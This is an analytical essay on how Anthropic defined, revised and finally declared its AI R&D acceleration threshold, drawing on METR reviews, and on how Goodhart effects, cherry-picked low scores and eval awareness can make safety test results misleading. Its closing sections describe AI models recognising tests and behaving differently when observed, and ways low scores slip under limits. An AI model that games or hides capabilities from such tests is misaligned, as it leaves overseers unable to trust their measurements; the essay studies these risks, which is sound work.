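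METR's most basic objection to the survey was that the answers were too coarse. "Less than 50 per cent" covers everything from no chance to nearly even odds. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45 per cent, Anthropic could have published the same summary. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent", or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also doubted that employees can answer such questions accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it wary of people's own estimates. It was especially sceptical when staff who had hardly used a model forecast how much more it could do with better tools.

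The missing answer was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic misreported its own data by counting it as a "no". METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up. One answer in sixteen makes little numerical difference, but counting this one as a "no" made the reported result unanimous. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

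METR considered the remaining faults minor. Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, and people may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, checking only the answers that implied more risk skews the result. Some of the eleven may have been thinking of a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant, and a follow-up might have led one of them to answer "yes".

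The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the top that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Participants therefore knew that a worrying answer could count toward ASL-4 and that Anthropic didn't expect one.

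Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, sixteen "no" answers would be statistically compatible with about one in six employees believing the opposite. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffolding improvements in the Risk Report, which made it sound as though the staff had ruled out more than they had.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model can speed up research enormously without replacing a researcher. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. An employee at such a company could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a junior colleague, even if the company's progress had doubled in speed. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research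 would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons.

Anthropic gave METR evidence that it did not publish, namely examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR found that this evidence meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk but did not establish that the risk was very low.

### What lapsed with AI R&D-4

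On 24 February, two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out AI R&D-4, Anthropic removed that threshold. Version 3.0 kept a single level, which GovAI identifies as Anthropic's previous definition of AI R&D-5. The lowest AI R&D threshold therefore rose from doing a junior researcher's job to doubling the pace of AI progress.

When Anthropic removed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, it also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case. The case would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. In version 3.0, Anthropic only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold. GovAI notes that the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

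Anthropic also changed how it treats doubt, which I think matters more. Under the old rule, a model counted as above the threshold unless Anthropic could show it was below. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold only when Anthropic determines that it could compress two years of progress into one, so a model Anthropic is unsure about counts as below. Anthropic made this change just as its tests had stopped producing clear results.

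Dropping the security requirement at AI R&D-4 made no practical difference, because Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 security for other reasons. Anthropic also created a category for high-stakes sabotage, which covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could undermine its work. A model can enter this category well before it can do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic responds by describing the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring in each Risk Report. This gives outsiders regular information, which the old affirmative case might not have done, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

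Anthropic rewrote the threshold when the model closest to it, Opus 4.6, was already on sale, which looks bad by the standard of the opening section. But Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year earlier, so Anthropic can't have started it because of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses. AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold with a milder response. The July 2026 version still says that adding such thresholds may be sensible, but Anthropic has not added any.

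### Progress or productivity?

Readers soon noticed that the new definition was ambiguous. To "compress two years" of progress into one could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of capability improvement.

Researchers' productivity can double long before the pace of progress does. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait just as long for the chips to finish an experiment. Anthropic explains in a footnote to version 3.1 that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean making two years of progress in one, a gain of about 81-fold.

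On the productivity reading, Opus 4.6 was over the threshold on the day version 3.0 took effect, if employees' own estimates are taken at face value. According to SmarterX, the 16 employees who answered the question about Opus 4.6 also reported that it had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent. The average increase was 152 per cent, to about two and a half times their normal output. If only one of them gave the top figure, the other fifteen still averaged about 115 per cent.

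METR's doubts about self-reported productivity also apply to these figures. Anthropic's reading is the more natural one, because the original sentence was about AI progress. But the clarification ruled out the interpretation under which Anthropic's existing model might already have met the threshold.

Anthropic described the change differently in two places. On its updates page, it wrote that the edit did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the policy's changelog, it made a similar statement but added that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect the company's intent.

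Anthropic added a second way to reach the threshold, which is for its models to replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. This makes the threshold easier to reach in principle. But if METR is right that progress can speed up dramatically before full automation, the pace of progress will probably double first, which is the other way to reach the threshold. Anthropic also specified that AI must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, so hiring more people or buying more chips would not count.

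The most important change was to the baseline. Version 3.0 compared the current pace with the average for 2018–2024, a fixed period that outsiders can study. Version 3.1 compares it with the pace that Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Nobody can observe that pace, because AI is contributing. The new baseline makes the threshold harder or easier to reach depending on whether Anthropic believes that people alone would now be making faster or slower progress than they did in 2018–2024.

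### The baseline decides the result

In July 2026 Anthropic added another comparison. Under version 3.4, the pace must be double the expected rate and also double the fastest "extended" rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models. In practice, the faster of these two baselines decides the matter:

acceleration factor = current pace ÷ the faster of the two baseline paces

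The effect can be large. Suppose an index of AI capability rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped with research, and by 14 points a year during its fastest run of three model generations. Suppose also that it is now rising by 22 points a year.

| Baseline | Baseline pace | Acceleration factor | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pace | 10 points a year | 22 ÷ 10 = 2.2 | Yes |
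| Fastest sustained pace | 14 points a year | 22 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.57 | No |

Both rows use the same models and scores. The company passes the threshold at 20 points a year if the baseline is the average, but not until 28 if the baseline is its fastest run.

Anthropic also changed the last condition of the definition, and both edits make the threshold harder to meet. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that it seem "likely to lead" to it.

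In the changelog, Anthropic says it had been discussing how to treat AI progress that was steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. In the invented example, progress without AI might have slowed to 7 points a year because chips had become scarce, while AI kept the actual pace at 14. The factor would be 2 under version 3.1 and 1 under version 3.4. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate, and a steady pace is not good evidence of that. It also said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

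This explanation is reasonable, and the fastest past pace is at least one that really occurred. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but fine. However, in the steady case AI would be responsible for half of all progress. Anthropic also wanted the threshold because AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, and that reason applies whether or not the overall pace is rising. The slowdown might also be temporary. If the supply of chips recovered, progress could jump, and no earlier trigger would have prompted the company to prepare.

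Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to cross one. Anthropic promised in version 2.1 to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.4 lets it publish them on the day they do. A month after the July change, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

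Under the July definition, Anthropic decides when AI's contribution to research became "significant", and therefore which past years can serve as the baseline. In the invented example, the fastest run, 14 points a year, might have come when AI was already writing some of the code. If outsiders persuaded the company to exclude that run, and the next fastest was 11 points a year, the acceleration factor would be exactly 2.

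## A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's real figures soon came almost as close to the threshold as those invented ones. In August 2026 it said publicly that its acceleration factor was below 2. On 10 November it said that it had met its AI R&D threshold, though not because of any model it had released.

### The August report, in public and in private

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July. A week before that date, Anthropic raised the bar for its AI R&D threshold. In the public version of the report, it acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes had produced the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping up the faster pace.

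Anthropic admitted that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal benchmarks could hardly keep up with its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were by then making heavy use of Model 2, an unreleased model stronger than any the company was selling, to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work.

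Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR was able to read. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version included the first part of this judgement but left out the statement that exceeding 2 was plausible.

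METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. A leading indicator moves before the scores of finished models do.

If an index of AI capability normally rises by 10 points a year, it would rise by 19.7 points if progress sped up by a factor of 1.97, and by 20 if it sped up by a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic's public wording, "less than 2", was therefore accurate but not very informative, and METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

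In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Someone who puts the chance that it had at 40 per cent could agree with both statements.

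### How METR arrived at "about twice"

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day and covered a later period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

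Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well-specified if a program or a person can easily grade the result, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. News reports tended to leave out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press story, reported that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

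The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the original index to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast AECI scores had risen before and after October 2025:

growth since October 2025 ÷ growth from March 2024 to October 2025 ≈ 1.9

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
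|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| The team's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a new model is the first to solve a certain batch of problems. How much it has improved on its predecessor depends on how much harder those problems are than the ones its predecessor solved, which the analyst has to assume. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data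 can't show which end of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is nearer the truth.

METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'. The figure of 1.9 may also overstate the recent pace, because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025.

Unreleased models pushed the estimate the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in a September system card to about 1.7 in another, before METR estimated 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) The scores of the newest internal models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then returned to its old rate, as someone could argue from the released models alone. According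 to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected this result. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized Anthropic's insider footnote, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

A doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase.

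That 80 per cent is a subjective guess, as METR acknowledged. One researcher it interviewed described experiments that nobody had bothered to run when the coding alone could take two days, and said that colleagues now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. New methods can also raise the pace without help from AI researchers. Epoch AI analysed four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to the arrival of models that reason before they answer.

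The share matters because of the baselines in Anthropic's policy. One of them is the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Set the earlier pace at 1 and the current pace at 1.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase of 0.9, then without AI the pace would now be 1.18, and

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

On this strict reading, the pace would have to reach almost 2.7 times the earlier one before Anthropic met the threshold. But the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, which suggests that other causes may account for the rest. If so, this reading is too strict, but a company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold met could still have defended it.

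### Why twelve times faster is not twelve times the progress

Anthropic's employees gave a far larger number. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average for October was about twelvefold.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In a survey of people who use AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The polls also concern a different quantity, because faster work at a desk doesn't shorten a training run, and quick experiments may not produce anything useful.

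In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR works out how the two quantities are related. Cotra did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Progress in AI comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods, and faster research speeds up only the methods. Anthropic's 2025 estimates, for example, put yearly growth at 4.2-fold from computing power and 8.4-fold from methods, or about 35-fold combined. To get two years' progress in one year without buying chips any faster, Anthropic would need roughly a 300-fold gain from methods, which would have taken about 2.7 years at the old rate. Methods would therefore have to improve 2.7 times as fast as before, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

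Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas economic model, in which labour and experiments matter about equally. If the supply of computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, the speedup in improving methods is only the square root of the speedup in labour. Improving methods 2.7 times as fast therefore takes about seven times as much labour (2.7² ≈ 7).

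| Speedup in research labour | Speedup in better methods | Overall acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The first row starts from a calculation that METR (2026) published in July. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code. If they had previously spent half their time coding, the same kind of economic model gives a labour speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The true figure would be higher if AI also helped with the other half of their work, and lower if the extra code was worse or more verbose.

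All three rows describe the start of an acceleration. As researchers use up the easy ideas faster, each further improvement takes more work, so the speedup in labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that Anthropic needs a labour speedup of about tenfold today, and notes that the staff polls came surprisingly close. Cotra also calls the estimate very uncertain, and agreement between a rough model and an emoji poll isn't strong evidence for either. But the exercise shows that a twelvefold speedup in labour is compatible with a twofold speedup in progress.

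Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The pace was about double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic's last condition, that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, also looks satisfied. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent this over the next year.

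Cotra's reading is weakest where it moves from METR's comparison to Anthropic's definition. METR measured against the average pace over nineteen months, part of which was slow, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended run. If that run was only 10 per cent faster than METR's average, an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 1.7. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but METR's public figures alone don't establish it.

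Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was accelerating the company's work but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". Five days after METR published them, Anthropic declared the threshold met.

### Three prospectuses and a system card

Anthropic made the declaration in its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It filed the prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Rijo (2026) noticed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the first amendment, which mainly filled in the third-quarter accounts, also added text on AI safety. Zinner compared the passages on acceleration.

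| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
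| 10 November | Second amendment | It has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The change on 2 November is easy to overlook. In October Anthropic had warned investors that something might happen, and a week later it acknowledged that it already had, at least once. On 10 November it also deleted the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold."

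Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has good reason to include bad news in one. It faces no comparable penalty for describing 1.97 as "less than 2" in a Risk Report. This difference may help explain why the clearest statement appeared in a financial filing. Two days after the declaration, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

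The declaration is compatible with the system card published a day earlier because the two documents concern different ways of reaching the threshold. One way is for a model to replace Anthropic's research staff, and the company wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. The other concerns the pace at which the company's models improve from one to the next, which isn't a property of any single model. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling to meet this second condition. It said it had based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

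Suppose a company's capability index normally rises by 10 points a year. Its newest released model scores 18 points above the best model of a year earlier, an acceleration factor of 1.8. But its staff are training a stronger model, and from the early results they forecast that the yearly gain will reach 23 points by spring, more than double the normal rate. Under a rule like Anthropic's, that forecast is enough to meet the threshold, even though no released model shows a doubling.

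Such a rule makes sense because much of the evidence, as Anthropic noted in the prospectus, "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time finished models show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old, and the company may already be using their successors to do more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure, so a company that waited for conclusive scores might never get them.

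But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but they were among the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public assessment.

### What followed from the declaration

Anthropic's policy contains the list of plans that the company introduced in February, such as ambitious security research and central records of AI development, and a promise to describe its progress in Risk Reports. The policy does not require the company to pause at this threshold or to move any set share of its staff or computing power to safety.

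Several of these plans were on Anthropic's roadmap before the declaration, so it is hard to identify anything the company had to start doing on 10 November. The policy's two remaining promises to delay don't take effect automatically either. They cover models that reach the threshold, and Anthropic named no such model. They also depend on evidence about how close its competitors are and how careful they have been.

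Outsiders would have trouble detecting even a voluntary shift of effort. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. So there is no public figure from before the declaration to compare with a later one.

The business plan in the prospectus also makes a voluntary slowdown less likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, as the core of that plan. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, the company is trying to bring about what the threshold is meant to detect. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

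In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and would publish further reports. Twenty days later, Dario Amodei announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models. The pause costs Anthropic far more than anything its policy requires at the AI R&D threshold. It also leaves the company free to keep using its strongest models for its own research, the activity the threshold is about.

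### A late admission or an early declaration?

There is a case that Anthropic made its declaration late. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, 118 days before the declaration. By mid-August Anthropic had itself called this "plausible" in a document the public couldn't read, but it waited almost three more months and declared only after METR had published an estimate of about 2. Under the policy, expecting a doubling also counts, so the relevant date is when Anthropic first expected one. Because its business plan depends on AI building better AI, it may have expected one for some time.

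The opposite case is also strong. Most of the researchers who had seen the private evidence doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July. METR's main estimate for October was still slightly below 2, and one alternative was 1.4. Anthropic could have cited any of this evidence, or the strict reading of its baseline, and waited for another generation of models. Instead it acted on a forecast, which people usually ask developers to do when the evidence lags, but which few companies do voluntarily.

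The declaration was early in the sense that no measurement had yet reached the threshold, but Anthropic already thought the threshold might have been crossed, and by the standard of its own earlier policy that made the declaration late. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was below. A company that privately considers a doubling plausible cannot show that, so the trigger would have fired by August at the latest, leaving aside the older policy's different baseline. Under the present rule, doubt has no consequences until Anthropic makes a determination.

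Under the older policy, however, a doubling would also have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic's leaders did not expect to achieve without a long pause. Holden Karnofsky argued that people who face such a penalty will find reasons not to report a crossing, and Anthropic might never have written the word "plausible" if it had meant stopping work. The events of November fit that argument, since Anthropic made an uncomfortable finding before it had to, at a threshold where doing so had few consequences for it. They fit just as well with the simpler explanation that METR's estimate and the approaching share sale left Anthropic little to gain from waiting.

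Knowing when Anthropic's staff first forecast a doubling would help decide between these explanations, and publishing the date would reveal little that a rival could use.

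## What happens to a test score once a decision depends on it

Anthropic's acceleration factor was so close to 2 that the choice of baseline could determine whether the company had crossed its threshold. Small choices like this affect any score near a limit. Goodhart's law predicts that such a score becomes less reliable once a decision depends on it.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its basic set-up, a regulator cannot observe the real goal, so it relies on a proxy and allows only what scores at or above a cut-off. A capability trigger instead lets a developer release models that score below the cut-off.

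### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The regressional form comes from noise. If a measurement is the truth plus a random error, selecting on the measurement also selects on the error. Suppose a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on its virology problems. That version probably knows less virology than the others, but it was probably also unlucky on the test. If luck varies as much between versions as ability does, a version that scores 6 points below the average is only about 3 points less able. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayes' theorem gives the size of the correction, as it does here.

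In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal within the range studied but not beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In virology, researchers might find that, among weak models, ten more points on the written problems go with slightly better help in the laboratory. Near the top of the scale, a model might learn to work out why an experiment failed, which would make it far more useful to a novice but add only a few points to its score. A limit based on the weak models would then be too high.

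The causal form arises when somebody intervenes and breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks without teaching them the subject. Similarly, a developer could train its model to refuse questions about viruses. The score might fall from 55 to 20, and ordinary users would get less help with dangerous tasks, but the model would still have the knowledge. Anyone who stole the weights could train away the refusals and use it. If the limit was meant to trigger stronger protection of the weights, it would fail to do so.

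The adversarial form needs a second party with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if a trigger fires when AI writes 90 per cent of a company's code, engineers who want to avoid the consequences could have AI draft the code and then submit it as their own. The recorded share would fall while AI did as much of the work as before.

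*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing hard for a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tails of its error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Tests of AI models can produce very large errors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, once ran a hacking test with a configuration mistake that made it impossible to solve. Every model would have failed it, however dangerous, so a developer looking for its model's lowest score would have found it on that test.

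### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Companies care a lot about these scores because journalists and customers read them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected random contests from the site for three months to find models that companies were testing privately. They found 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Companies did not have to publish the scores of private models, so they could test many versions and publish only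 the best. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

The researchers measured the benefit directly by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their simulations are less useful because the paper reports the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty versions in another.

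LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote. LMArena also said that every provider could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the identical copies differed by no more than chance. It promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel.

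LMArena is right that the identical copies' scores could differ by chance, since each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. But a company exploits chance when it publishes the best of many scores. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after the release, so a lucky score doesn't last. Safety tests rarely have this protection, because the public doesn't retest a model in large numbers after its developer publishes a low virology score.

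Singh and colleagues also showed how training can move a score. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 problems with an AI judge, so results on it show little about the Arena itself. That objection is fair as applied to the leaderboard, but many safety tests are also fixed sets of problems.

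### When a low score is the convenient one

With a safety trigger, the developer gains from a low score, which is much easier to get than a high one. Raising a model's score takes skill, but a missing tool, a short time limit or a marking bug will lower it, and the tester only has to overlook the fault.

Take a model whose true score on a test is 53, where the limit is 50. The developer can choose from ten reasonable set-ups with different prompts, tools and time limits. Each gives the true score plus an independent error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of ten such results is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true score:

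53 − 1.54 × 3 ≈ 48.4

The developer can therefore report a score under the limit, from a test it really ran, for a model that is over the limit.

| What the developer reports | Average reported score | Chance of a score below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One set-up, chosen in advance | 53.0 | 16% |
| Lowest of 3 | 50.5 | 40% |
| Lowest of 10 | 48.4 | 82% |
| Lowest of 20 | 47.4 | 97% |
| Average of 10 | 53.0 | Under 0.1% |

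If the developer names one set-up in writing before running any, it can't choose a set-up by its result, and the score it reports will average 53. Luck would still put the model under the limit about one time in six. Reporting the average of all ten set-ups also prevents that choice, and it removes most of the luck, since the average has an error of only 3 ÷ √10, or about 0.95 points. Outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies unless the developer discloses all its runs. xAI, for instance, did not say how many runs it did before reporting 49 per cent on MASK.

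Neither method corrects a fault that all ten set-ups share. If they all lack a tool that would add 5 points, the average will be about 48, which is precise but 5 points too low. Reporting the highest score can therefore be justified when the test is hard to pass by accident, since a determined attacker would also keep whatever worked best. In this example, the highest of ten would average 57.6, which is too high but errs on the side of caution.

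*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision theory. Someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, because that estimate is probably too favourable. According to a table that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected, the estimate for the option chosen from three equally good ones is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. In a safety test, then, when the set-ups really differ in strength, the lowest score is due less to luck and more to poor elicitation.

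A tester can produce much the same result without hiding anything. If the limit is 50, a tester may look for mistakes and rerun the test after a score of 54, but has no obvious reason to after a 48. Rerunning only scores above the limit, at most twice, raises the chance of finishing below it from 16 to 40 per cent. METR noticed that Anthropic did something similar in its staff survey, following up only the worrying answers.

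### Misleading scores without cheating

Even a tester with no preference about the result can get too low a score if the test doesn't draw out everything the model can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used questions from a pool of 20 to elicit one particular ability, and found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. A developer that tests a new model with the questions that suited the old one may therefore unintentionally underestimate the new model's ability.

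A saturated test causes a different problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests. A trigger set at a score of 50 per cent would still fire on such a test, but one based on the pace of progress might not. If three successive models solve 80, 95 and 98 of 100 problems, progress seems to have slowed from 15 points to 3, even if the last model improved the most, because few problems were left for it to solve. An acceleration factor calculated from these scores would fall even though the real pace was rising.

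Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

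Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

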